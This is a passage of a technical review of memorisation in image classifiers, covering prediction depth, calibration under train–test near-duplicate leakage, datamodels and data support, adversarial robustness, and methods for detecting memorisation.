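In 2021, Baldock and colleagues looked for signs of difficulty inside the network. Each layer turns a picture into a new list of numbers. After each layer, they found the 30 training pictures with the most similar lists and took the most common label among them. A picture's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. If the most common label for a bobsled seen from above is "canoe" up to the ninth layer and "bobsled" from the tenth onwards, the picture's prediction depth is 10. If the label matches the final answer from the raw pixels onwards, the depth is 0.

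Twenty-five networks were trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and the results were averaged for each test image. Depth, meaning how late in its layers a network settles on its answer, had a correlation of −0.70 with the output margin (the gap between the two highest scores) and −0.69 with the input margin (the size of the pixel change needed to change the answer), with both margins on a logarithmic scale. So when a network settled on its answer late, both margins were usually small. A small output margin also means low confidence. With two classes, an output margin of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98, and a margin of 1 gives 0.73.

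A correlation of −0.70 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so many hard images could still get confident answers. Baldock and colleagues distinguish four kinds of image by comparing an image's depth when it is left out of training with its depth when it is included.

| Kind of image | Depth when left out | Depth when included | Birds in CIFAR-10, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Early | Early | Small garden birds, nearly always classified correctly |
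| Looks like a different class | Early | Late | Birds flying against a blue background, nearly always mistaken for aeroplanes |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | Late | Early | Ostriches, often misclassified |
| Ambiguous | Late | Late | Unclear photographs and rare kinds, with answers that vary between networks |

The birds that look like aeroplanes show that a network can settle on a wrong answer early, and so probably with high confidence. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fitted the ostriches' pattern, a nearest-neighbour vote in the fourth layer was right 98% of the time, but the full network was right only 25% of the time. The network had information that pointed to the right class and lost it in later layers. This finding doesn't provide a way to improve predictions on new images, because picking out the 100 images required training on them with their labels.

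A test image that nearly duplicates a training image should pass through the network much as the training image does, so its depth should be the one in the table's "included" column. An ostrich with a near-copy in training would then look like an easy image. A blurred photograph with a near-copy might still settle late but end with a large margin. Nobody seems to have checked this on actual near-duplicates. Baldock and colleagues provide related evidence from networks they trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. In the early layers, the vote among a mislabelled picture's neighbours still gave its original class, and it changed to the wrong label only in the later layers.

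### Evidence that memorising raises confidence

A classifier that has memorised a training image is almost automatically confident on near-duplicates of it. Training brings the correct class's probability close to 1 even for memorised images, and a test image that produces nearly the same numbers in the last layer must get nearly the same scores. It is less obvious whether memorising also raises confidence on images with no copy in the training set.

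Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, trained a 101-layer network on parts of ImageNet. On the smaller parts, it fitted every training label within a few thousand steps. After that, its error rate on held-out images stayed about level, but its average penalty on them rose steeply. This can happen because the penalty depends on confidence as well as on the answer. Suppose a network gets 20 of 100 held-out images wrong. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on each of those 20, the penalty for each mistake is 2.3. If that probability drops to 0.001, the penalty for each rises to 6.9, even though the number of mistakes is the same. Bornschein and colleagues concluded that the networks were mainly becoming "unduly confident" rather than choosing worse answers.

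Temperature scaling corrected this overconfidence. The method divides all of a network's scores by one number, the temperature, chosen on held-out images. Dividing the scores 4, 2 and 1 by a temperature of 2, for example, lowers the confidence from 0.84 to 0.63 and leaves the same class in first place. Since one temperature was enough for all images, the network's scores were probably inflated on images in general. The result therefore links overconfidence to the stage of training at which a network has fitted all its training data, but not to particular memorised images.

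In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) put a letter A, five pixels square, in the corner of one training image. After training, they pasted the same letter onto other images of that class and compared the network's probability for the class with its probability when they pasted a random patch instead. In the clearest CIFAR-10 case, the probability was 0.72 with the letter and 0.66 with the random patch. In the next four cases, the difference was 0.04 or 0.05. These were the five largest effects in 100 trials, and in some trials the letter lowered the probability. The effect also varied with the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. So a detail unrelated to the class that appears in only one training image can raise confidence, though by a small and unreliable amount. A near-copy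 shares almost every detail with a training image, so its effect should be far larger.

In the most extreme case, a network is confident on unseen images despite having learned nothing about the classes. For *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels but different starting weights. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they grew more confident as training went on, but also disagreed more with one another, and their accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either the training images or the unseen ones.

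This shows that a network can be highly confident about an unseen image without knowing anything about its class. The networks would have agreed if they had all used the label of the most similar training picture and judged similarity in the same way. Instead, each apparently labelled the space between the memorised pictures in its own arbitrary way, with high confidence nearly everywhere. Real labels leave much less room for this, so the result does not show that an ordinary classifier's confidence is equally uninformative.

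*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models, which became overconfident when further training made them memorise too much.

### Overconfidence without memorisation

If only memorising made networks overconfident, overconfidence would be a useful sign of it. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that this is not so. They studied logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier with one weight per input number, under ideal conditions. The data follow exactly the kind of rule that the classifier assumes, and there are far more examples, *n*, than weights, *d*, so it cannot fit every label individually. It is overconfident all the same. At any confidence *p* above one half,

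$$p - \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence } p) \approx C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n},$$

where $C_p$ is a positive number that depends on *p*. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the overconfidence but does not remove it.

The classifier is overconfident because a limited number of noisy examples cannot fix its weights exactly. Part of every score therefore comes from errors in the weights, and the classifier counts that part as evidence too. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 weights, it was overconfident at every confidence level. Bai and colleagues also constructed a different kind of classifier that is underconfident at some levels, so overconfidence is not universal. Their theorem doesn't cover large networks, which often have more weights than training images. Memorising may well add to overconfidence in those networks, but overconfidence alone doesn't show that a network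 has memorised anything.

Researchers still disagree about what causes overconfidence. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives memorisation as the usual explanation but also cites contrasting findings. One study attributes overconfidence to a function that most modern networks apply in every layer, which can produce confident answers far from the training data. Another found that a network's design matters more than its size, and that some recent designs are among the best calibrated. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, describe the link to overfitting as hypothesised or observed, and cite conflicting reports on whether training methods meant to prevent overconfidence work.

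Correcting overconfidence after training has been more successful than explaining it. Huang and colleagues list ten weaknesses of earlier correction methods, such as checking only the predicted class's probability, and report better results with their own method. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) corrected EVA02-Large, a strong ImageNet classifier, on one set of images, and the improvement carried over to a separate test set. All such methods assume that the images used for the correction resemble those the classifier will later be used on, and near-duplicates break that assumption.

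### When the confidence is justified

When a benchmark's test set contains near-duplicates of training images, high confidence on those duplicates is justified. Recht and colleagues found that networks classify nearly all of them correctly, so a confidence of 0.97 on one is, if anything, too low. The network is overconfident only if we use that number to estimate its accuracy on new images of the same kind.

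An invented example shows what this does to a calibration check. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, each with 95% confidence. Forty of the test images have near-duplicates in training, and the network gets 98% of these right. It gets 85% of the other 60 right. Its accuracy on all 100 is

$$0.40 \times 98\% + 0.60 \times 85\% = 90.2\%.$$

The check shows a gap of about 5 points between confidence and accuracy. On fresh images, the gap is 10 points, assuming they are as hard as the 60 without copies. If a share *s* of the test images has near-duplicates, the measured gap is 10 − 13*s* points. The gap vanishes at *s* = 0.77, and the network looks perfectly calibrated even though its performance on fresh images has not changed.

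Recalibrating on the same images would lower the confidence from 95% to about 90%, which matches the accuracy of the mixture, but the confidence would still be 5 points too high for fresh images and 8 points too low for near-duplicates. Lane describes a diagram that could reveal the mixture. It splits the predictions at each confidence level into two groups of images, chosen to differ as much as possible in accuracy, and plots each group separately. However, the groups depend on what the images look like, and a near-duplicate may look no different from other test images. A list of matched images would separate the near-duplicates directly.

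Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026), in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, describe a much more severe real case than the invented one. They trained networks to name the script type in 715 page images from 171 medieval Hebrew manuscripts. The networks classified small square patches of each page. In one set-up, the researchers divided the data by page, so the training set usually contained other pages from the test manuscripts. In the other, they kept all pages of each manuscript together in either the training set or the test set. They tested every page once in each set-up.

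They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total.

| Patches of manuscript pages, November 2026 | Other pages of the manuscript in training | Manuscript new to the network |
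|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 43.0% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.065 | 0.444 |
| Share of patches in the highest confidence bin | 87% | 60% |
| Average confidence in that bin | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Accuracy in that bin | 95.7% | 54.0% |

The networks were right almost every time on familiar manuscripts but barely more than half the time on new ones, with nearly the same confidence on both. The overlap here is looser than near-duplication, since two pages of one manuscript are not near-duplicates. Part of the difference may also come from the training sets, because the networks trained on nearly all the manuscripts when the data was split by page, but on only about 137 when it was split by manuscript. Even so, nobody could have told from the confidence on familiar manuscripts how unreliable it would be on new ones.

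Confidence was still somewhat useful on the new manuscripts. When the researchers averaged the patch predictions for each page and ranked the pages by confidence, 67% of the answers in the more confident half were right, compared with 41% in the less confident half. A user could sensibly check the less confident pages first, but a third of the answers in the more confident half were also wrong.

When Naryzhnyi and colleagues chose a temperature using manuscripts outside the training set, the calibration error on patches fell from 0.444 to 0.064, but the error on whole pages did not improve significantly. Averaging over patches had already lowered the confidence for whole pages, and the temperature lowered it further, to an average of 44%, although 54% of the answers were correct.

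Brain scans show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* reports calibration errors of 0.023 to 0.038 for four networks when all of a patient's scans were kept in the same split, and 0.003 to 0.009 when scans were split without regard to patient. The collection has no exact duplicates, so having different scans of the same patients in the training and test sets was probably enough to make the networks look almost perfectly calibrated.

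A low calibration error also means little when nearly every answer is right. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the confidence a model stated in words with the probability it computed internally, on clean images where it answered 99% of questions correctly. Both had a low calibration error. But when a correct answer was compared with a wrong one, the internal probability was higher for the correct answer 92% of the time, and the stated confidence only 49% of the time, which is about chance. The same problem arises with near-duplicates, because a network can get nearly all of them right. If it is 98% confident on every one and gets 98% right, it is perfectly calibrated on them, even though its confidence can't show which answers are wrong.

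### Confidence on actual near-duplicates

Few researchers have measured confidence on near-duplicate test images separately. Vangala and colleagues did so in 2026 for the brain scans they had checked for leakage. Average confidence was 0.923 on test images with a near-duplicate in the training set and 0.908 on the rest. If near-duplicates made networks much more confident, the difference should have been larger.

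This is a weak test, however, because the copies had not inflated the test scores in this collection either. Average confidence on the other scans was also already above 0.9, so it had little room to rise. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a collection in which copies clearly raise accuracy, such as CIFAR-100.

Attri and Guth's set-up could provide a cleaner test. Random labels give a network no class features to recognise, so it can reliably give a CIFAR-10 test image the label of its near-copy in the training set only if it has memorised that near-copy. If the 20 networks confidently gave these images their near-copies' labels while disagreeing about the rest of the test set, the confidence would have to come from the near-copies. The published averages can't show whether this happens, because they cover the whole test set and the 286 matched images are too few to affect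 them visibly.

### Where the network looks

An attribution map marks the parts of an image that most affect the network's output, so it might show whether the network recognised the class or matched a memorised picture. A map that highlights the sled rather than the spray would suggest recognition.

So far, attribution maps have not separated the two. Vangala and colleagues found that 29.1% of the attribution lay outside the brain for scans with a near-duplicate in training, and 28.1% for scans without one. They take this as evidence against memorisation, arguing that a network that has memorised a scan doesn't need anatomy to classify it. I don't think that follows from the maps alone, because a brain's folds can identify a scan as well as anything in its margins can.

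Naryzhnyi and colleagues got a similar result with manuscripts. They tested two networks on 37 pages that neither had trained on. One network had trained on other pages of nearly all the same manuscripts, and it classified 82% of the patches correctly, compared with 36% for the other. Yet 26% of the attribution fell on ink for both networks. The attribution maps were coarse, with only 7 by 7 cells per patch, and the researchers draw no conclusion from them about which features identified the manuscripts.

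A single map can also mislead by omitting regions that are sufficient on their own. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which several separate regions were each enough for a network to classify the image as a goldfinch with high confidence, and some of these regions were missing from the usual maps. So even if a map highlights the sled, the spray alone might have produced the same prediction.

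Testing networks on only part of an image gives clearer evidence. About a quarter of the manuscript patches contained no writing, only margins, binding or background. On patches that an automatic filter flagged as blank, networks that had trained on other pages of the same manuscript named the right script 73% of the time, compared with 25% for networks that had not. A patch without writing doesn't show the script, so the networks must have recognised something else about the manuscript. For brain scans, *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* reports a balanced accuracy of roughly 80 to 93% when only the area outside the tumour was visible, and 36 to 48% when only the tumour was. Guessing among the three tumour types would give 33%. However, the networks had never trained on masked scans, and may have failed on the isolated tumours partly because the images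 looked so unfamiliar.

Attribution has been more informative about memorised training images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* includes a small test on CIFAR-10 that marks the parts of an image most responsible for its memorisation score. In a picture of a dog that resembled a horse, these parts were around the body. The head, which was typical of a dog, had negative values, meaning that it did not require memorisation. So one picture can contain both features common to its class and details that require memorisation, and a single confidence value combines the two.

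### Agreement between networks

Another common check is to train several networks and see whether their predictions match. Attri and Guth cite earlier work in which the disagreement between independently trained networks closely tracked their error on new images. Their own random-label networks would have failed this check, since each gave a different answer with high confidence. But the result depends on what differs between the networks.

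Networks that differ only in their random seed train on the same images, so if the training set contains a near-copy of the overhead bobsled photograph, all of them have trained on it. In the running example, about 95% of such networks correctly classify the test photograph as "bobsled", most of them with high confidence. They may all depend on the same near-copy, so their agreement is not necessarily independent confirmation.

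Training networks on different subsets of the images can reveal when a correct answer depends on a near-copy. If each of 20 networks trains on a random 70% of the images, about 14 will have the near-copy and 6 will not. About 13 of the 14 will answer correctly, but only one or two of the 6 will, because networks without the near-copy are right a quarter of the time. The total is about 15 correct, down from 19 when all 20 networks have the near-copy. The stronger evidence is that the mistakes are concentrated among the networks that lacked one particular training image. Ilyas and colleagues used this kind of dependence to find leaked test images.

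The size of the subsets matters. Baldock and colleagues measured agreement among 25 networks trained on the full training set and among 250 trained on random selections of 90% of it. In both cases, networks agreed more about images with a low prediction depth. But with 90% selections, about 90% of the networks would still have the near-copy and roughly 88% of all answers would be correct, so the overhead bobsled would look like a fairly easy image. With two near-copies in the training set, only one network in a hundred would lack both.

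Networks trained on different subsets can agree on an answer without recognising the features of the class. A network that identifies bobsleds by the ice track will do so whichever 70% of the photographs it trains on, because the track appears in hundreds of them. The networks also agree firmly on the wrong answer for the birds that look like aeroplanes. Training on subsets can show that a confident answer doesn't depend on one photograph, but testing whether the networks recognise the sled requires pictures of bobsleds away from the track.

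## How easily the correct answer is lost

Training on random subsets can reveal that a correct answer depends on particular photographs. Researchers can then count how many training photographs they must remove before the answer changes. For the overhead bobsled, removing the near-copy might be enough. If so, a confidence of 0.97 is poor evidence that the network would recognise another bobsled from that angle. Researchers have also tested correct answers by making small changes to the test image rather than the training set.

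### A formula for each test image

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to predict how a network would classify a given test image if it trained on any chosen part of the training set. Their tool, the datamodel, is a simple formula, and each test image has its own. Building one takes three steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing, say, half of the images.
2. Train a network on each subset and record the margin of the correct class on the test image.
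3. Fit a formula that gives every training image one weight and predicts the margin by adding up the weights of the images in the subset:

$$\text{margin}(S') \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

Here $S'$ is the subset, $\theta_i$ is the weight of training image $i$, and $\theta_0$ is a constant. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero, which suits the expectation that only a few training images should matter for any one test image. Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin over a record of right and wrong answers because the margin also measures how close the network came to a different answer.

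In 2022 they trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, each taking about 17 seconds. They used the same networks for all 10,000 test images. On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual ones. The formula also worked when they chose which images to remove. After they took out between 10 and 1,280 images and retrained, the predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96. They could not explain why a plain sum describes the training of a neural network so well.

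Datamodels are closely related to Feldman and Zhang's influence scores. A datamodel's weights match the influence estimates, apart from a constant factor, if one fits the formula to right and wrong answers instead of margins, uses half-size subsets and drops the penalty.

### The search for data support

Finding a test image's data support exactly would require removing every possible set of training images in turn and retraining each time. The datamodel reduces the search to one candidate set of each size, made up of the images with the largest weights. Ilyas and colleagues removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 images, trained 20 networks after each removal, and estimated how many images they would have to remove for the average margin to reach zero.

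They then checked the estimates by removing exactly that many images and retraining. The average margin fell below zero for only 67% of the test images. When they removed 20% more images, this rose to 92%, so they used the larger number of images as their final estimate. The final estimates are therefore mostly upper limits, and a smaller set might also work. A negative average margin doesn't guarantee that most networks are wrong. For example, three networks with margins of 1, 1 and −3 have a negative average, but two of them are right.

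For about half of 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, the estimated support was at most 250 training images, or 0.5% of the training set. (The paper gives 0.4%, which matches the figure of 200 images in its introduction.) For 20% of the test images, the estimated support was below 40. Because the sample was random, it may include a few images that the networks got wrong even with the full training set.

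The sets of training images chosen for removal using datamodels were much smaller than those chosen using other methods. One alternative removed the training images most similar to the test image in the network's internal features, and others used quick estimates of influence. Even the best of these alternatives had to remove more than 600 images to change the answer for 20% of the test images. The training images that a prediction depends on are therefore not simply the test image's nearest neighbours.

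### Removing images and mislabelling them

Predictions are even easier to change by mislabelling training images. For each of the 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues found the wrong class with the highest average score and gave that label to the training images with the largest weights. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images was enough to change the prediction.

Those predictions may have depended on many more than 35 images. Suppose a test image shows an ordinary side view of a bobsled, and the training set has hundreds like it. If 35 of them are removed, the network can still learn the same thing from the others. If the same 35 are instead labelled "canoe", they give the network evidence for a wrong answer, which may be enough to change its prediction. Mislabelling images therefore tests how easily wrong labels can mislead the network, and finding out whether it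 needs those images requires removing them.

### Confident predictions that depend on few examples

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) found that removing a few training examples can change some confident predictions, not only hesitant ones. They studied text rather than images, using five tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a film review was positive or negative. Their classifier was logistic regression, applied to either word counts or the output of the language model BERT.

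One method uses a formula to estimate how far removing each training example would shift the predicted probability, then adds up the largest shifts until the total is enough to change the answer. Repeating the estimate within the resulting set often produced a smaller set. When the classifier used word counts, the method found a set for 78% of the film reviews, and retraining without it nearly always changed the prediction. These sets contained an average of 151 of the 6,920 training examples, but many had only tens. The method found a set for only 12% of the graded essays.

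Changing a text classifier's less confident predictions tended to require removing fewer training examples. But removing relatively few would also have changed some confident predictions, so the number required provides some information that confidence does not. In one case, the classifier labelled a positive film review negative, and removing a single training example, a negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs, corrected the mistake.

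Yang and colleagues caution that it is not entirely clear what a small set means, and that several different sets may each be enough to change the same prediction. Their results also don't show how often an image classifier is confident about an answer that depends on a few training images.

### When a small support points to a near-copy

Many test images with a small data support have no near-copy in the training set. Recht and colleagues, using a loose definition of a match, found near-copies for 8% of the CIFAR-10 test images. But 20% of the sampled images had an estimated support below 40, so near-copies can account for at most about two-fifths of these low-support images.

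Ilyas and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the support without further training, by adding up a test image's datamodel weights, largest first, until the sum exceeds the average margin. These estimates agreed well with those from retraining. Removing a few training images can therefore be enough to lose the correct answer, either because their weights are large or because the margin is small.

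| Invented example | Average margin | Largest weights | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead bobsled with a near-copy in training | 3.5 | 4.5, then about 0.02 each | 1 |
| Bobsled that looks much like a toboggan | 0.5 | about 0.06 each | 9 |
| Ordinary side view of a bobsled | 6 | about 0.02 each | about 300 |

The second bobsled has a small support because it lies near the boundary between two classes, where a slight loss of evidence can change the answer. Its confidence reflects how close it is to the boundary. If only one rival class matters, a margin of 0.5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.62, and a margin of 3.5 to 0.97.

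Good evidence that a prediction depends on a near-duplicate would therefore be high confidence and a support of one or two images that closely resemble the test image. High confidence makes a boundary case unlikely. The visual check is necessary because a single photograph of a rare kind can have the same effect as a copy. The published estimates don't show how many CIFAR-10 images meet these conditions, because the smallest set that Ilyas and colleagues removed had 10 images. On CIFAR-100, removing the memorised partners of the affected test images, usually one each, lowered accuracy on those test images by about 27 percentage points, so the answer often stayed the same without the partner.

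Several copies of an image can mask one another in a datamodel, as they do in influence scores, so each may get only a small weight even though the support must include all of them. Building the datamodel from smaller subsets of the training set reduces this problem. Ilyas and colleagues show a test image for which datamodels built from 10% subsets found a group of near-duplicates that those built from 50% subsets missed. However, small subsets are worse at isolating the one or two training images that the prediction for an unusual photograph may depend on.

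Later work has looked for better ways to predict the effect of removing data. *MAGIC* (2025) addresses the same problem as datamodels. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, test their method by removing the top-ranked training images and measuring how the prediction changes. They point out that adding up separate scores can count near-duplicates twice, since a second copy adds little to the first. Their method instead scores a whole set at once, by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without it.

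### Mislabelled images and small changes to the picture

The other kind of brittleness concerns changes to the test image. An adversarial change is designed to make a network give a wrong answer, and it can be too small for a person to see. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The input margin measures how large a change must be to make the network give a wrong answer.

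Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that memorising wrong labels can make a classifier easy to fool even if it remains accurate on unaltered images. Suppose the images fall into *k* equally common clusters, each from a single class, and a random share $\eta$ of the training labels is wrong. If the number of training images is at least

$$\frac{k}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta},$$

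then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every cluster contains a mislabelled training image. A classifier that fits all its training labels is wrong at each of those points, and an attacker can turn any image in the cluster into the mislabelled one by a change no larger than the cluster's width. With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and a probability of 95%, about 76,000 training images are enough. The classifier may still get every new image right, because nobody will take exactly the mislabelled picture again.

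How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how tight the clusters are. If two bobsled photographs differ in almost every pixel, turning one into the other is a large change. Sanyal and colleagues therefore tested networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, with some of the labels randomised. As they randomised more labels, the error on altered images rose sharply, while the error on unaltered ones grew much more slowly. In a simpler task with noisy versions of two digits, most successful alterations moved an image close to a mislabelled training image in the network's internal representation.

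*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) later strengthened this guarantee, but found in experiments that natural labelling errors did less harm than uniformly random ones. For linear models, Hao and Zhang (2024) proved in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that fitting noisy data can leave a model open to attack even if the true rule is not. However, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) had shown in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that linear classifiers given adversarial training, which uses altered images, could fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error on altered images, as long as the alterations were moderate.

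### Rare images and small changes to the picture

Unlike a mislabelled image, a correctly labelled rare image can help a network classify others of the same kind, but adversarial training can remove this benefit. When Sanyal and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 95.3% to 92.8% with weak alterations to the training images and to 81.6% with stronger ones. Using Feldman and Zhang's influence scores, they found pairs of very similar training and test images that an ordinary network classified correctly but an adversarially trained one did not. The adversarially trained network had apparently failed to fit the rare training image and so misclassified the similar test image. They picked these pairs by hand, so the examples don't show how much of the drop in accuracy happened for this reason.

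Adversarial training doesn't always prevent memorisation, though. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, about 9,000 training images, an adversarially trained network still fit all but 997 of the training labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* even cites evidence that such networks memorise more training images than ordinary ones.

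In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing whether predictions that depend on a memorised image withstand small changes. They continued adversarial training on CIFAR-100 until the network had fitted nearly all the atypical training images. They then compared typical test images with those on which a memorised training image had an influence above 0.15.

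| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, 2021 | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 57.8% | 21.9% |
| Typical test images | 88.3% | 51.0% |
| Test images influenced by a memorised image | 40.1% | 8.3% |

The attack made the network misclassify roughly two in five of the typical images it had classified correctly, but almost four in five of those influenced by a memorised image. During training, accuracy on the influenced images gradually rose towards 40% when they were unaltered, but stayed around 10% when they were altered. The network resisted about 80% of attacks on the memorised, atypical training images themselves, but this robustness hardly carried over to the test images that benefited from them.

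Part of the gap must come from how Xu and colleagues chose the images. They counted a test image as typical only if ordinary networks classified it correctly at least 80% of the time, so the typical images were easy by design. The other images probably started with smaller margins, and an answer with a small margin is easier to change whether or not it depends on a memorised image.

Memorising atypical images also made the network worse at classifying typical ones. When trained without atypical images, it correctly classified 92% of typical test images, and 52% after an attack. When trained with all of them, it classified 85% and 44% correctly. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. In ordinary training, the atypical images did not have this effect.

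In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10. They ranked the training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. An adversarially trained network could reach 100% accuracy on altered versions of the 5,000 hardest images if it had trained on those images, but got practically none right if it had not. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the training set raised accuracy on altered test images from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered it on unaltered ones from 87.2% to 84.7%.

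An ordinary network trained on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.6% accuracy on the test set, almost as much as one trained on the 10,000 easiest. With adversarial training, the hard images alone gave 19.9% on unaltered test images and 8.7%, worse than guessing, on altered ones. Lee and colleagues propose that such images lack features that survive an attack, so the network can fit their altered versions only by using details of the individual picture. Removing the hard images helped less as the permitted alterations got smaller, so the finding may have little bearing on networks trained in the ordinary way.

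*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) reports that, in ordinary networks, a training image's memorisation score rises roughly in line with curvature, a measure of how sharply the training penalty bends as the picture changes slightly. High curvature suggests that the network may treat a memorised picture and slightly changed versions of it quite differently. Earlier, *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) found high curvature around rare images, mislabelled images, and duplicates with conflicting labels.

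### The missing test on near-duplicates

Nobody seems to have tested separately whether small changes are more likely to overturn predictions that depend on a near-duplicate. Xu and colleagues' group of images mixes near-duplicates with separate photographs of rare kinds, and the two could behave very differently. A near-duplicate may be so close to the training image that the network resists small changes to both. But even a slight shift of the frame can alter most pixels by more than the attacks in these experiments allow, so the near-duplicate may instead lie outside the small region around the training image where the network has learned to keep its prediction stable.

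Much of the material for such a test already exists. One could divide the CIFAR-100 test images in Feldman and Zhang's high-influence pairs into those that Barz and Denzler identified as copies and the rest. For each image, one would measure the smallest change that makes an ordinarily trained network give a wrong answer, and compare it with the result for unmatched images that the network classifies with equal confidence. If confidence were not held equal, one could again mistake a small margin for an effect of memorisation.

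## How memorisation is detected in image datasets

Feldman and Zhang published their influence scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Most image datasets have no such scores, so anyone who suspects that a classifier depends on near-copies has to look for them another way. The methods that take the least computation need only the network's own training run, and those that take the most need hundreds of thousands of extra networks.

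| Method | What it measures | Networks trained in published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour search | How alike two images look | 1 |
| Memorisation score and influence | Accuracy lost when a training image is left out | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| Consistency score | Accuracy on an image left out of training | 2,000 for each size of training set |
| Datamodel | How far each training image shifts the margin on a test image | 300,000 |
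| Second-split forgetting | How soon a network loses an image after moving on to other data | 1, at about twice the usual cost |
| Loss curvature | How sharply the training penalty bends around an image | 1, at about 4 to 14 times the usual cost |
| Forgetting and cumulative loss | How hard an image is to learn | 1 |

Neighbour search, which Barz and Denzler used on CIFAR, only finds pictures that look alike. Retraining can show whether the network's answer for one of them depends on the other. The methods in the last three rows need little compute because they rely on signs of memorisation in a single network's training.

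### Leaving images out of training

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, defined the consistency score for training sets of every size:

$$C_n(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{|D|=n}\Big[\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(D\setminus\{(x,y)\})}[h(x)=y]\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a random set of $n$ training images that excludes the image $x$ and its label $y$, and $h$ is a network trained on $D$ using the procedure $A$. The consistency score is the average of $C_n$ over all sizes $n$. Computing it directly for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 repeats for each image and size, would require more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues instead trained 18,000 networks, 2,000 at each of nine sizes from 10% to 90% of the training set, and tested each one on all the images it had not trained on.

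At a single size, the consistency score is the second term of the memorisation score. The first term is usually near 1, so the memorisation score is close to one minus the consistency score. For the overhead bobsled, the memorisation score is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, and one minus the consistency score is 0.80. The gap is larger when a network can't fit its whole training set, as with the networks that Lukasik and colleagues trained on ImageNet.

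Training on random subsets of several sizes could also reveal dependence on a single image. A random tenth of the training set has a 10% chance of containing a given picture, and a random half has a 50% chance. Suppose networks classify the second overhead bobsled correctly 95% of the time when trained with its near-copy and 25% of the time without it, whatever else they train on. Their accuracy on it would be 32% with a tenth of the training set, 60% with half and 88% with nine-tenths. Accuracy on a typical image is already high with a small training set, so a steady rise would suggest that one picture has a large influence, though that picture could be a copy or a separate photograph of something rare.

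Accuracy on the lowest-ranked images stayed low even when the networks trained on 90% of the data, and was sometimes below chance. Jiang and colleagues judged these images to be mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as a burning forest and a fallen bottle. With more data, the networks did worse on the ambiguous ones because they had learned the usual pattern more firmly. The researchers compare this to children who start saying "goed" instead of "went" as they hear more English.

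Feldman and Zhang compared four network designs and found that their scores differed roughly in line with their accuracy, so published scores should be a reasonable guide to other networks of similar accuracy. Reusing them saves a lot of work. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), which studies networks that learn tasks one after another, needed more than 3,500 networks for its experiments. Oh and colleagues reduced the work by testing only the hardest 5% of their tiles, which assumes that memorisation of the other 95% hardly differed between their two kinds of network.

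### Datamodels as leak detectors

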